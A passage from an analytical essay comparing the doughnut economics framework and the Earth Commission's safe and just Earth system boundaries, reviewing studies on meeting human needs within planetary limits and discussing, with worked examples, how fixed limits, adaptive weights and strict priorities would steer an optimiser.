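The summary by Oxford's Environmental Change Institute, where Raworth teaches, highlights the contrast between the top and bottom rows. It gives less attention to the middle group, which accounts for most of the world's overshoot. Per person, however, the richest countries have about two and a half times as much overshoot as the middle group. Using a single year's data also understates their responsibility. According to earlier research that Fanning and Raworth cite, wealthy countries are responsible for about 90 per cent of all the carbon dioxide ever emitted beyond fair shares, compared with about 50 per cent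 on the one-year method.

Fanning and Raworth see these results as a reason to end countries' dependence on economic growth. Their data partly support this. Overshoot grew along with the economy, but shortfall shrank, and the richer groups of countries have more overshoot and less shortfall. Growth has not brought the world into the doughnut, but the data can't show how much of the fall in shortfall would have happened without growth.

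### Two rings without a link

When a village gets electricity for the first time, the shortfall falls by the same amount whether the power comes from coal or the sun. If it comes from coal, the carbon later adds to the overshoot, but no calculation in the doughnut connects the two changes. Fanning and Raworth acknowledge that there is "no directly traceable link between the social and ecological domains".

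They accept this because it lets the social foundation include anything people need. Having a friend to rely on in trouble, or a say in government, requires no particular quantity of steel or energy, but either can be an indicator if a survey can count the people who lack it. Researchers who instead calculate how much energy or cement a decent life takes can connect needs directly to environmental limits, but can say little about friendship or democracy.

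The doughnut sets targets for the world but doesn't show the environmental impact of reaching them. A government can manage this gap because it has other ways to estimate what a power station will emit. An optimiser would need such estimates for all the social indicators at once. They would have to come from a separate model, and any mistake in that model would carry over into the plan.

The doughnut's social foundation also does not show whether damage to the planet caused people's hunger. A family that loses its harvest to a drought counts as short of food, and so does a family that loses its harvest to a war. The Earth Commission began with the harm that damage to the planet does to people.

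### Harm to people in environmental units

*Safe and just Earth system boundaries* covers five areas: climate, the living world, fresh water, nutrients and aerosols. The Commission measures them with eight global indicators. For each indicator, it first estimates a safe limit, which should keep the Earth system stable. If people would suffer significant harm even within that limit, the Commission looks for a second, just limit in the same unit. The final limit is the stricter of the two.

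Using one unit lets the Commission compare the limits without deciding how many flooded homes are equivalent to one melting ice sheet. It estimates the warming at which each harm becomes unacceptable, and a limit of 1.0°C is stricter than one of 1.5°C.

The just limit came out stricter in three cases:

| Quantity | Safe limit | Just limit | State when assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming since 1850–1900 | 1.5°C | 1.0°C | 1.2°C |
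| Regional haze (optical depth) | 0.25–0.50 | about 0.17 | 85% of people breathe air beyond the just limit |
| Surplus nitrogen from farming, million tonnes a year | 61 | 57 | 119 |

The clearest case is haze, where the safe limit is meant to protect the monsoon. To protect health, the Commission used official air-quality standards to set a maximum of 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air, averaged over a year. It converted this into an optical depth of about 0.17, well below the level that endangers the monsoon. Outdoor fine particles cause an estimated 4.2 million deaths a year, so dirty air kills people at levels too low to disrupt the monsoon. The nitrogen limit changes only slightly, to account for the risk of nitrate in drinking water.

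In the other five cases, the Commission aligned the just limit with the safe one, reasoning that damage to rivers, soils and habitats also harms the people who depend on them. By 2023, the world had already crossed seven of the eight global limits. Under the safe limits alone, the count would have been six, because warming had passed the just limit for climate but not the safe limit of 1.5°C.

### What counts as significant harm

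The idea of significant harm comes from international law, as Gupta, Abrams and colleagues explain in *Thresholds of significant harm at global level* (2025). In the Trail Smelter case of 1938–1941, about air pollution across the Canada–United States border, the tribunal held that a country must not cause serious injury to another's territory. The UN's 1997 convention on shared rivers includes a duty not to cause significant harm. The 1992 climate convention mentions the idea only in its preamble, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to large emitters wanting to avoid paying compensation.

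In the 2023 assessment, significant harm means widespread and severe effects that threaten people's existence or can't be undone. Examples include death, lost livelihoods, displacement, chronic disease and the loss of secure food or water. The harm must come from a change in the Earth system and go beyond what would have happened anyway. The Commission considered harm that past generations have done to people alive today, harm that people today may do to future generations, and harm between countries and communities now. It also considered justice towards other species.

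The Commission never agreed on how many people must be harmed for the harm to count as "widespread". Its members considered limits that would protect the average person but not the bottom half of humanity, limits that would leave out the bottom 10 per cent or 1 per cent, and limits that would protect everyone. They also looked at thresholds used elsewhere. In one report on disasters, an event counted as a disaster if it killed ten people and displaced a hundred. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, treats an additional 100 million people affected by floods, or a billion more facing water scarcity, as a severe risk. The Commission's members found harm to a billion people unacceptable and thought ten was a rather low threshold for a planet of 8 billion, although they noted that a driver who kills one person is held responsible.

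Gupta and colleagues call the exercise "subjective, normative and difficult". They now suggest that harm to 1 per cent of the world's population (about 80 million people) might be the absolute upper limit, and concede that this falls short of the UN's promise to leave no one behind. Meeting that limit would still require enormous changes, since by their estimate 11 to 84 per cent of humanity is currently exposed to harm from crossed limits, depending on the area.

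### From 1.5°C to 1.0°C

The Commission based its safe limit for the climate mainly on tipping points, such as the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet. It rated the likelihood of triggering one as moderate above 1.0°C of warming, high above 1.5°C and very high above 2.0°C. It set the safe limit at 1.5°C, the lower of the two temperature goals in the 2015 Paris Agreement.

It then estimated how many people would face dangerous conditions at different levels of warming. One measure was the wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity. Above a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, the human body can no longer cool itself. At 1.0°C of warming, tens of millions of people already lived in places that reached this level on at least one day a year on average. At 1.5°C, more than 200 million people could live with average annual temperatures above 29°C, hotter than people have historically been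 used to. More than 500 million could be exposed to sea-level rise, most of which would take centuries to arrive.

These figures count people exposed to a danger, some of whom would escape harm. The sea-level estimate does not account for coastal defences or migration, and both it and the 29°C estimate use the 2010 population. But the three measures leave out storms, droughts and failed harvests, so the total number of people at risk could be higher. The Commission concluded that the limit must be 1.0°C or lower to avoid exposing tens of millions of people to significant harm.

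Even at 1.0°C of warming, tens of millions of people faced extreme humid heat, and the Commission labels that level as the point where exposure becomes high. The world had already passed it before the assessment appeared. The Commission thinks a return may not be possible for the foreseeable future, and recommends compensation and help with adaptation in the meantime.

The gap between the safe and just climate limits also depends on how much risk the Commission was prepared to accept. Its safe limit of 1.5°C accepts a moderate likelihood of reaching a tipping point. If the Commission had accepted only a low likelihood, the safe limit would have been 1.0°C, the same as the just limit, and taking people into account would not have changed the climate target. The just limit is also close to the original planetary boundary that Earth scientists set in 2009, 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide,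 which is consistent with about 1.0°C of warming.

### When the stricter limit is hard on people

The test covers harm from a changing planet but not harm from the effort to protect it. Under the Commission's groundwater limit, people should not pump out more in a year than rain and rivers put back. Water levels are falling in 47 per cent of the world's basins, and farmers there would have to pump less. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* acknowledges that meeting the limits without wider changes "could significantly harm current generations". The Commission calls for redistribution and compensation to prevent this, but neither is part of the limits. Its diagram does include a minimum of water, food, energy and infrastructure for everyone, as the inner edge of a "safe and just corridor", but that study gives no figures for the minimum.

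Choosing the stricter limit has favoured people so far because no just limit has been looser than the safe one. Gupta and colleagues expect this could change, perhaps for surface water and groundwater. Suppose people in a dry region need 30 units of water from a river that can spare only 20. A limit based on their needs would be 30, and the safe limit would be 20. Choosing the stricter limit would protect the river but leave people short of water, so somebody would have to weigh people against nature.

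The village's new coal-fired electricity counts differently in the two frameworks. In the doughnut, the electricity reduces shortfall and the carbon adds to overshoot. Under the Commission's climate limit, the carbon counts because it will expose other people to heat and floods, but the benefit to the village doesn't count. A sea wall that protects a million people wouldn't change the climate reading either. Gupta and colleagues defend this focus on the cause of harm. They object to a standard under which people are safe only if they can afford to adapt, and ask why anyone should have to suffer a harm that makes adaptation necessary.

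For an agent trying to meet a target, the main difference is that the doughnut's social indicators measure people directly, while the Commission's climate limit is a temperature. The Commission used harm to people to decide where to set that limit, but the target is met once warming is down to 1.0°C, however people are faring.

### One number for justice

The 2023 assessment drew criticism as soon as it appeared. In *‘Safe and just’ climate boundary has already been breached, says contested study*, the Carbon Brief journalist Ayesha Tandon (2023) collected reactions from researchers who had not worked on it. She notes that much of the criticism of planetary boundaries is that it is subjective to reduce complicated risks, which vary from place to place, to single global thresholds. Adding justice to the thresholds makes that subjectivity harder to avoid. Frank Biermann, a professor of global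 sustainability governance at Utrecht University, welcomed the attention to justice but told Tandon that definitions of it "belong in the political space". Erle Ellis of the University of Maryland objected that a small group had named itself the Earth Commission and was deciding what was just for humanity without consulting it. In a commentary in *Nature* that his university, the LSE, summarises, the law professor Stephen Humphreys questioned whether the new indicators could provide a quantitative foundation for protecting the global commons.

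By contrast, Åsa Persson of the Stockholm Environment Institute, who had worked on the original boundaries but not on this assessment, praised the Commission for treating justice in a nuanced yet workable way.

The Commission's local limits are a partial answer. Under one of them, people should alter the monthly flow of any river by no more than 20 per cent. Altering every river on Earth by that much would total 7,630 cubic kilometres a year. The actual total is 3,553, less than half, so the world would meet a limit set only on the global total. But only 66 per cent of the land area meets the limit locally, and the Commission counts the global limit as crossed because it requires every river to comply. Warming has no such local limit. The Commission acknowledges that its analysis was too coarse to show systematically which social groups would suffer most.

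The Commission's members mostly accept the charge of subjectivity. Steven Lade told Tandon that there is obviously no one way to quantify justice. The assessment describes some subjectivity as inevitable and lists precautions: several levels of risk for the main limits, ratings of confidence in the safe limits, and an independent process for choosing the Commission's members. Joyeeta Gupta, one of the Commission's founders, said "We are not dictating anything to anybody" and described the numbers as a proposal for political debate, open to correction.

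This is a fair reply to Ellis, since anyone can examine the published estimates and argue for a different limit. It is less convincing as a reply to Biermann. The Commission could not agree on how many people it is acceptable to harm, but a limit of 1.0°C still implies accepting harm to tens of millions. A government that reads the assessment can see this and choose 0.5°C instead, or spend more on protecting those at risk. An optimiser given only "1.0°C" as its target has neither the exposure estimates behind that number nor any sign that people still disagreed about it.

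## Can everyone's needs be met within the limits?

An agent told to keep every person above a minimum and every environmental pressure below a limit can succeed only if both are possible at once. If they aren't, people's needs conflict with environmental limits, and rewording the goal won't change that. The main studies, published since 2018, reach very different conclusions. One finds that more than 10 billion people could live decently within the limits, while another finds that, on present trends, it will be impossible by 2050 to meet everyone's minimum needs within the climate limit.

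This question has two parts. The first is whether there is a compatible end state, a way of living in which everyone has enough and every limit holds. The second is whether there is a compatible path, a series of steps from today's world to that state that harms no one on the way. For example, a city might work very well without cars, but banning them tomorrow would strand everyone without bus service. Most of the research so far is about end states.

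### What countries have managed

O'Neill, Fanning and colleagues (2018), in *A good life for all within planetary boundaries*, looked for a country that already met its people's needs within environmental limits. They compared about 150 countries on eleven social indicators and seven environmental ones, mostly with data for 2011. Like the 2025 doughnut, they divided the environmental limits into equal shares per person and counted the impact of imported goods. For the climate, they started with about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, the amount humanity could emit between 2011 and 2100 with a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C of warming. Spread evenly over those years and among 7 billion people, this comes to 1.61 tonnes per person a year.

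No country did well on both the social thresholds and the environmental limits. The United States met nine of the eleven social thresholds but exceeded its share of all seven environmental limits. Sri Lanka exceeded none of its shares but met only three social thresholds. Vietnam was a partial exception because it met six social thresholds and exceeded only its share of carbon dioxide.

O'Neill and colleagues then estimated the resources needed to extend each social achievement to everyone. For each threshold, they calculated the median resource use of the 20 countries closest to it. The median country emitted about 1.5 times its share of carbon dioxide at the thresholds for food and sanitation, and more than six times its share at those for secondary schooling and life satisfaction. They concluded that everyone could probably have enough food, sanitation, electricity and an income above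 $1.90 a day without significantly crossing the limits. This understates the 50 per cent excess on carbon dioxide, although the excess on the other limits was generally smaller. The more demanding goals, which include democracy, equality and satisfaction with life, were associated with two to six times the sustainable level of resource use.

The higher range reflects how countries have reached these goals so far, which may be quite different from what the goals require. Rich countries tend to be democratic and to burn a lot of fuel, so the median country at the democracy threshold has high emissions whether or not democracy requires them. O'Neill and colleagues found that most of the demanding goals are only loosely connected to resource use, and they suggest pursuing these goals by other means, such as reducing inequality. Among the demanding goals, secondary education is an exception because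 it is closely connected to resource use.

In *The Social Shortfall and Ecological Overshoot of Nations*, Fanning, O'Neill and colleagues (2022) followed more than 140 countries from 1992 to 2015 and found no evidence that any was moving towards the doughnut. Over that time, the average country met one more social threshold and crossed one more environmental limit. In the countries with the largest social shortfalls, the average shortfall fell from 43 to 33 per cent while average overshoot rose from 6 to 19 per cent. The wealthy countries gained much less from their extra consumption. Their overshoot rose from 3.0 to 3.5 times beyond a fair share, while their already tiny shortfall fell from 1.7 to 1.4 per cent. Costa Rica consistently got more social benefit from its resources than any other country, but it too crossed more limits over time.

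They also extended each country's trends to 2050. By then, more than 100 of 147 countries would have used up their share of carbon dioxide, compared with 74 in 2015. This statistical projection continues past trends, so it can't show what a government could achieve by changing course. It may also overstate social progress, since it leaves out the damage a less stable planet would do to people's health and incomes.

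How a limit is shared among countries affects which of them appear to exceed it. Fanning and colleagues used a climate limit of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which the world passed in 1988. This was stricter than the 2018 study's limit, yet they found only about half of countries over their share, compared with two-thirds in the 2018 study. This is probably because the earlier study compared a single year's emissions with an equal annual allowance, while the later one added up everything a country had emitted since 1850. Under the later method, a country that industrialised late could still have some of its allowance left.

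### Adding up what people need

A survey of existing countries cannot find an arrangement that no country has tried. Rammelt, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of meeting minimum access on critical earth systems*, started instead from a list of needs and calculated the pressure that meeting them would put on the planet. They set two levels, one for a life of basic dignity and a higher one for escaping poverty. At the higher level, each person has:

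- 2,500 calories of a healthy diet a day
- 100 litres of water a day for drinking, cooking and washing
- 255 kilowatt-hours of household electricity a year
- 15 square metres of housing
- 4,500 kilometres of travel a year

With the average technology of 2018, providing all this emits 3.45 tonnes of greenhouse gases per person a year. Food accounts for more than half, at 1.91 tonnes, and household electricity for only 0.13.

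If everyone below the higher level had risen to it in 2018 and everyone else had carried on as before, global emissions would have been 26 per cent higher, but the use of water, land and fertiliser only 3 to 5 per cent higher. The richest 4 per cent of people already cause more emissions than this increase. Rammelt and colleagues had no worldwide data on who lacks what, so they estimated it from the distribution of income, which makes the share of people below the minimum especially uncertain. They put it at 62 per cent of humanity for the climate calculation. A later Earth Commission report, which used the same method and found the same extra emissions, put it at 43 per cent.

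The comparison with the rich is a strong argument for redistribution, but redistribution alone would not be enough for the climate. If everyone had lived at exactly the higher level in 2018, humanity would have emitted 26.9 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases that year. The limit that Rammelt and colleagues cite for an even chance of staying below 2°C is 12.3 billion tonnes a year. Even an equal world at this modest standard would have to cut its emissions by more than half through cleaner technology or different habits.

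### The safe and just corridor

The Earth Commission's 2023 assessment drew a corridor between a minimum for everyone and its environmental limits, but did not quantify the minimum. Gupta, Bai and colleagues (2024) quantified it in *A just world on a safe planet*, using the calculation that Rammelt and colleagues had developed. The ceiling of the corridor is the stricter of the safe and just limits. The base is the pressure on the planet if everyone had the higher minimum and no more. Both are in the same units, so anyone can check whether the base lies below the ceiling.

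| Pressure per year (land: total area) | Actual, 2018 | Everyone at the minimum, 2018 | Everyone at the minimum, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases, billion tonnes | 38.0 | 26.9 | 33.6 |
| Surface water, cubic kilometres | 3,215 | 866 | 1,081 |
| Groundwater, cubic kilometres | 1,072 | 289 | 360 |
| Land, million hectares | 5,848 | 1,590 | 1,985 |
| Phosphorus, million tonnes | 21.9 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
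| Nitrogen fertiliser, million tonnes | 117 | 29 | 36 |

If everyone lived at the minimum, the world would need about a quarter of the water, land and nutrients it used in 2018. The limits in these areas have therefore been crossed mostly because of consumption above the minimum. Greenhouse gas emissions would still be 71 per cent of their 2018 level, because even a basic diet and a small home currently cause a lot of emissions.

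In 2018 the base was below the ceiling in all six cases. By 2050, with 9.7 billion people, the corridor between them is narrower in every case, and for the climate it disappears even if everyone lives at the lower level, the one for basic dignity.

Gupta, Bai and colleagues attribute much of the narrowing to population growth, but that can't fully explain what happens to the climate corridor. If everyone lived at the lower level in 2050, they would emit 23.9 billion tonnes a year, less than the 26.9 billion that still left a corridor in 2018. The likely reason is that carbon dioxide accumulates. The climate limit is a temperature, which depends on all emissions up to that point, so three more decades of emissions would leave less room for a similar way of life than there was in 2018.

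The projection also assumes that a meal or a kilowatt-hour will cause as much pollution in 2050 as it did in 2018. The paper tests what happens if technology improves instead. If the carbon emitted per unit of energy falls by 30 per cent, as the International Energy Agency expects by 2050, bringing everyone up to the higher minimum would add 16 per cent to emissions instead of 26. But the paper does not test an energy system without fossil fuels. It calls the result a thought experiment and says that radical decarbonisation, together with redistribution, could reopen the corridor.

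The Global Commons Alliance, which hosts the Commission, presents the finding more optimistically in *No safe planet without justice*, describing the research as showing that all humans can escape poverty and be safe from environmental harm, provided there is a just transformation. The calculation shows only that a basic minimum for everyone wouldn't exhaust the planet's land, water or nutrients. Whether everyone's needs can be met within the climate limit depends on a transformation whose effects the authors did not model.

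The global totals for water also hide local shortages, because nobody can move large volumes from wet regions to dry ones. The world as a whole may therefore have a corridor even if farmers in northern India do not. Globaia reports that 86 per cent of people live in places where at least two of the Commission's limits have been crossed.

### Why the answers differ

*Measuring the doughnut* (Schlesier, Schäfer and Desing, 2024) reaches the most encouraging conclusion: at least technically, more than 10 billion people can live sustainably with a decent standard of living. Empa, the Swiss research institute where two of the three work, explains that the calculation assumes today's state-of-the-art technology, so future advances could allow a higher standard. However, Miyuki Iiyama, of the Japanese agricultural research centre JIRCAS, notes that the study calls for large cuts from today's levels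 of carbon dioxide, biodiversity loss, and phosphorus and nitrogen pollution.

Much of the disagreement comes from whether studies assume state-of-the-art technology or the average technology in use. The clearest evidence is a more recent study, *Water, land, materials, and emissions for providing decent living standards* (Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues, 2026), which estimated the needs of people in 176 countries. In its efficient scenario, people use renewable energy, eat less meat, and walk or cycle more. Bringing everyone up to a decent standard of living would then take the equivalent of 1 per cent of the world's 2015 emissions, 7 per cent of its materials use, and 2 per cent each of its land and water use. Rammelt and colleagues had put the extra emissions at 26 per cent. The two studies use different lists of needs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the gap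 probably comes from technology and diet.

The next table compares several estimates of what a minimum for everyone would emit.

| Standard of living | Technology and habits | Greenhouse gases per person, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic dignity (Rammelt and colleagues) | Average in 2018 | 2.45 |
| Escape from poverty (Rammelt and colleagues) | Average in 2018 | 3.45 |
| Decent living (Vélez-Henao and colleagues) | Renewable energy, less meat, more walking and cycling | 1–4, depending on the country |
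| Sufficiency, including a social life | Today's | 3.9 |

The last row comes from Hot or Cool's *A Climate for Sufficiency* (2025), which counts what people need to take part in society as well as bare necessities. It compares its 3.9 tonnes with a 2035 ceiling of 1.1 tonnes per person for keeping warming within 1.5°C. The 2018 study's limit of 1.61 tonnes is looser because it is set for 2°C, and it covers only carbon dioxide. Even with renewable energy and less meat, the decent life in the third row fits under either ceiling in only some countries. Materials and water look easier. Vélez-Henao and colleagues estimate a need for 2 to 5 tonnes of materials and 98 to 328 cubic metres of water per person a year, below the 2018 study's equal shares of 7.2 tonnes and 574 cubic metres. In his summary of the research, *Providing decent living standards for all is possible* (2025), Vélez is confident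 that everyone's decent living fits within the safe and just space, but for emissions that depends on which climate limit is used.

The answer also depends on how high the minimum is set. O'Neill and colleagues counted people as having enough income at $1.90 a day. The doughnut's current line is far higher, so the finding that physical needs fit within the limits may not hold for it. Rammelt and colleagues left out schools and hospitals. Gupta, Bai and colleagues checked the effect of such omissions by adding 20 per cent to the minimum for energy, which barely changed the result. But this check probably understates what these services would need, because the energy minimum in their method covers only household electricity, a very small part of the total, and building a hospital also takes concrete and steel.

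*Prosperity Within Limits* (Chancel, Mohren and colleagues, 2026) examines the conditions under which incomes around the world could converge by 2100 with warming below 2°C. This is a far more demanding social goal than 2,500 calories and 15 square metres, but the study tests it against one environmental limit instead of nine. Its model emphasises a shift of economic activity towards sectors that use few materials, which the researchers say standard climate-economy models treat as a by-product of development.

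The number and strictness of the limits matter a great deal, because adding a limit can only shrink the set of acceptable worlds or leave it unchanged. The 2018 study replaced the climate boundary of 350 parts per million with the 2°C goal, since even the most optimistic scenarios available at the time ended the century at 420 to 440. This was sensible for a study meant to guide policy, but the 2°C goal is an easier target than the doughnut's own. The study also had no indicator for synthetic chemicals. The Earth Commission plans to add limits for the ocean and synthetic substances in its second phase, which could narrow the corridor further.

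All these calculations also depend on the size of the population. If the world had held 9.7 billion people rather than 7 billion, the equal share of carbon dioxide in the 2018 study would have been 1.16 tonnes instead of 1.61. The researchers take the forecast population as given, but an optimiser might treat population as something to change.

On balance, the evidence suggests that a world where everyone has a basic material minimum could stay within most of the limits, if people used the best technology and shared resources far more equally. The climate limit is the hardest to meet. A way of life with almost no emissions could meet the limit on annual emissions, but reaching 350 parts per million or 1.0°C also requires dealing with the carbon people have already released.

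### From an end state to a path

van Vuuren, Doelman and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring pathways for world development within planetary boundaries*, simulated how the boundaries would fare over time under different policies. They used IMAGE, a computer model of the global environment, with a baseline that continues current trends, as the Planetary Security Initiative (2025) explains. In the most ambitious scenario, governments cut emissions, people change their diets and waste less food, and farmers use water and nitrogen more efficiently.

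According to *New global model shows how to bring environmental pressures back*, from PBL, the Dutch environmental agency where van Vuuren works, these measures could return global pressures to their 2015 levels by 2050. But the world had already crossed four boundaries by 2015. In the ambitious scenario, the climate, nutrient and biodiversity boundaries remain crossed in 2050, partly because of inertia. In *How the world can develop without ruining itself*, from the Potsdam Institute, van Vuuren says they will still be crossed in 2100. He takes this as a reason to look for better policies. Unless someone finds them, an agent required to satisfy every boundary this century would have no acceptable plan, and its instructions would have to include a fallback.

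More modest aims look achievable sooner. In *Ending poverty without compromising climate goals*, from the international research institute IIASA in Austria, Jarmo Kikstra concludes that decent living for all and the world's climate goals are both within reach if emissions start to fall immediately. Kikstra was the lead author of a 2025 study of energy scenarios and also worked on the 2026 estimates for 176 countries.

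Any of these paths might still harm people. Iiyama points out that most of the measures in the van Vuuren study affect the food system, and that they are technically feasible but may not be socially or institutionally feasible. If millions of people eat less meat, the planet benefits, but herders and livestock farmers could lose their livelihoods unless they get help finding new ones.

Gupta and colleagues found that the environmental limits we have crossed already expose many people to harm. No plan can undo this immediately, so a path that literally harms no one is impossible. The practical question is how much further harm a path would cause, and to whom.

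One of the hardest choices is how fast to cut emissions. A world that emits 40 units of carbon a year and brings this down to zero in a straight line will emit 400 units in total if the cut takes 20 years, and 800 if it takes 40. Both paths end in the same clean economy, but the slower one leaves a hotter planet, with more people exposed to heat and floods. The faster one might close a village's coal plant before a replacement is ready.

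Vélez-Henao and colleagues estimate that a decent life also requires 26 to 29 tonnes of materials per person in homes, roads and other lasting structures. Building these for someone who starts with none would take roughly 5 to 15 times as much material as a decent life uses in a year. A study that compares only annual consumption with annual limits could miss this initial demand.

A limit on water use, for example, can hurt poor people if nothing else changes. Gupta, Bai and colleagues explain that where users pay the full cost of their water, restricting its use often raises the price beyond what poor households can afford. They suggest rewriting water permits so that governments can take water back in an emergency, reusing more water and refilling aquifers. These measures might keep a river within its limit and still leave families enough to drink. But the price could rise within months,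 while renegotiating agreements between countries that share a river may take years.

Redistribution could ease many of these problems at a fairly small cost. Fanning and colleagues cite a World Bank estimate which implies that transferring $3.1 trillion, less than 3 per cent of world income, would lift everyone above $5.50 a day. The transfer would count as harmful if harm means that anyone ends up with less than they have now, because the rich would lose some income. The Earth Commission's idea of significant harm is much narrower, and doesn't include a millionaire having to take fewer flights. By that standard, a path could take a great deal from the richest people without harming them.

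The Commission has begun to study paths as well as limits. *Charting a Transformational Course Toward a Safe and Just Future* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2026) calls for a transformation that is both just and rapid. For an event during the COP30 climate conference, IIASA (2025) scheduled a talk by van Vuuren on a pathway that stays within planetary boundaries. It matters a great deal whether an optimiser's goal covers the path as well as the end. An optimiser judged only on the state of the world in 2100 would have no reason to prefer one route to that state over another, even if one were faster or gentler.

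## Do fixed limits do away with trade-off weights?

Fixed limits have advantages over trade-off weights, but only in a world that can meet them. If every person could have enough while every planetary boundary held, nobody would have to decide how many hungry people are equivalent to a tonne of carbon. Weights would then be a problem only for indices that add people and nature together. At present, humanity is outside both rings of the doughnut, because some people lack the essentials and some planetary boundaries have been crossed.

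### The price inside a limit

Imagine a society whose welfare rises with its consumption, *c*, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. Consumption also puts pressure on the environment:

welfare = 2√*c*

pressure = 2*c*

If pressure must not exceed 10, the society can consume at most 5 units, for a welfare of 4.47. With a limit of 11, it could consume 5.5 units, for a welfare of 4.69. A limit of 10 instead of 11 therefore lowers welfare by about 0.22.

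Mathematicians call this price the limit's Lagrange multiplier and write it as λ. To find it, they replace the limit with a charge on pressure above 10, and look for the consumption that makes this expression as large as possible:

2√*c* − λ(2*c* − 10)

At the best choice, the welfare from a little more consumption exactly equals the extra charge. One more unit adds roughly 1/√*c* to welfare and 2 to pressure, so 1/√*c* = 2λ. With *c* = 5, this gives

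λ = 1 / (2√5) ≈ 0.22

A planner who set no limit but charged 0.22 for every unit of pressure would also choose 5 units. In a smooth problem like this one, the limit and the weight lead to the same decision. The society may have picked a limit of 10 because scientists saw danger there, without thinking about prices, but that limit still implies a price of 0.22. A limit of 20 would imply a price of 0.16.

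A limit that doesn't restrict what people do has a trade-off weight of zero. Stratospheric ozone is inside its boundary, so an agent that only had to respect the boundary wouldn't give up anything to thicken the ozone layer further.

### Why a limit can be better than a weight

The limit and the weight no longer lead to the same outcome once conditions change, for example when a new technology halves the pressure per unit of consumption from 2 to 1.

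| | Consumption | Total pressure | Welfare | Price of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old technology, limit of 10 | 5 | 10 | 4.47 | 0.22 |
| New technology, limit of 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.32 | 0.32 |
| New technology, old weight of 0.22 | 20 | 20 | 8.94 | 0.22 |

Under the limit, people consume twice as much and pressure stays at 10. Under the old weight, each unit of consumption adds so much less pressure that people consume four times as much, and pressure reaches double the permitted level. To keep pressure at 10, somebody would have to notice the new technology and raise the weight to 0.32. The best argument for limits is that scientists may be able to estimate a dangerous level of carbon dioxide, but they can't know the weight that would keep the world below it, because that weight depends on every future invention and on what people want to buy.

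The doubling depends on the shape of the welfare curve. If welfare rose with the logarithm of consumption, a fixed weight would hold pressure at 10 whatever the technology. But a planner would have to know the curve in advance to rely on this.

The old weight would be right and the limit wrong if every unit of pressure did 0.22 of harm, however much pressure there already was. The society would then be better off consuming 20 units and accepting the damage. The limit makes more sense if harm rises sharply at 10, so the dispute over planetary thresholds is also about whether to use limits or weights.

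An optimiser can adjust the weight as it goes, so it doesn't need to know the right one beforehand. Suppose it starts with a weight of 0.20 and, after each attempt, raises the weight by a hundredth of any pressure above 10 or lowers it by a hundredth of any shortfall below 10. With the old technology, the first attempt produces a pressure of 12.5. The optimiser raises the weight to 0.225, and pressure falls to 9.88. It then lowers the weight slightly, which brings pressure to 9.99.

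Ramirez and colleagues tested this method on a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They first tried 20 fixed weights, the largest around a million times the smallest. With the 14 smallest, the average stayed between about 50 and 54 per cent, and with the six largest it rose to 75 per cent or more. The adjustable weight hit 70 per cent with 15 of 20 step sizes. The classifier was then right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the nearest fixed weight that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search would probably have found a fixed weight that worked, and warn that a model which meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data.

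### When nobody can meet every limit

The example can also include a social foundation: people need at least 6 units of consumption in total. With the old technology, 6 units cause a pressure of 12. The new technology would reduce that to 6, which is within the limit. Until it arrives, no level of consumption satisfies both the minimum and the limit.

At 5.5 units, consumption is too low and pressure is too high, so the optimiser raises the adjustable weight on each. It can keep doing this forever without meeting both limits. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier which never stops growing often means that its constraint can't be satisfied. That makes the growth a useful warning, but it doesn't show which limit to relax.

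Someone could decide by penalising the percentage by which the society misses each target. Let *a* be the weight on shortfall and *b* the weight on overshoot. Between 5 and 6 units, the total penalty is

*a* · (6 − *c*) / 6 + *b* · (2*c* − 10) / 10

At 5 units there is no overshoot and a shortfall of 16.7 per cent. At 6 units there is no shortfall and an overshoot of 20 per cent. If *a* is 1.19 times *b*, the penalty is lowest at 5 units, but if *a* is 1.21 times *b*, it is lowest at 6. The best choice switches from one extreme to the other as the ratio of *a* to *b* passes 1.2, and a compromise such as 5.5 units is never better than both. A change in the weights too small for anyone to defend therefore decides whether the whole burden falls on people or on the planet.

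Squaring the percentages removes the jump, but the best choice still depends on the weights. It is 5.41 units with equal weights and 5.58 when the weight on shortfall is doubled. Squaring is also a value judgment, because it makes one breach of 20 per cent as bad as four of 10 per cent.

The real world resembles the example with the old technology. Every plan a government could carry out this year would leave some limits broken, so a rule that accepts only plans that leave none broken would reject them all. Even if everyone could have enough without crossing any boundary, an agent would need a way to rank plans that fall short until the world gets there.

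Accepting only plans that make no indicator worse would avoid weights in the meantime. This would protect people and nature from new harm, but it would rule out a huge gain on one indicator because of a tiny loss on another. A village without electricity couldn't have a coal plant, even a temporary one, because carbon dioxide would rise. And if several plans made nothing worse, the agent would still have to choose among them.

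### Strict priority

Another option is to rank the goals. An agent could reduce shortfall as far as possible and use overshoot only to break ties, or do the reverse. In the example, putting people first leads to 6 units of consumption and putting the planet first leads to 5.

Ranking one goal strictly above another gives the higher goal infinite weight. If social goals come first, lifting one more person above the minimum justifies any amount of carbon emissions. If the boundaries come first, a trivial reduction in overshoot justifies leaving any number of people hungry. Few people would accept either trade. The lower goal would also rarely affect the choice, because it matters only when two plans have exactly the same shortfall on the higher goal, which almost never happens.

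The natural repair is to treat small differences as ties, but this can make the ranking go round in circles. Suppose shortfalls within 1 percentage point of each other count as equal:

| Plan | Shortfall | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10.0% | 60% |
| Gas | 10.8% | 50% |
| Wind | 11.6% | 40% |

Gas beats coal because their shortfalls count as tied and gas has less overshoot. Wind beats gas for the same reason. But coal beats wind because its shortfall is 1.6 points lower. An agent comparing the plans in pairs could therefore switch between them endlessly. The tolerance also acts as a weight, since its size sets how much shortfall people must put up with in exchange for less overshoot.

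The doughnut would need many such decisions. Deciding whether people or the planet should come first doesn't settle the order of goals within each group, such as electricity and schooling for people, or the climate and fresh water for the planet.

### Limits on the chance of a breach

Nobody knows exactly how much warming a tonne of carbon will cause, so a climate limit usually comes with a probability, such as a two-in-three or an even chance of staying below 2°C.

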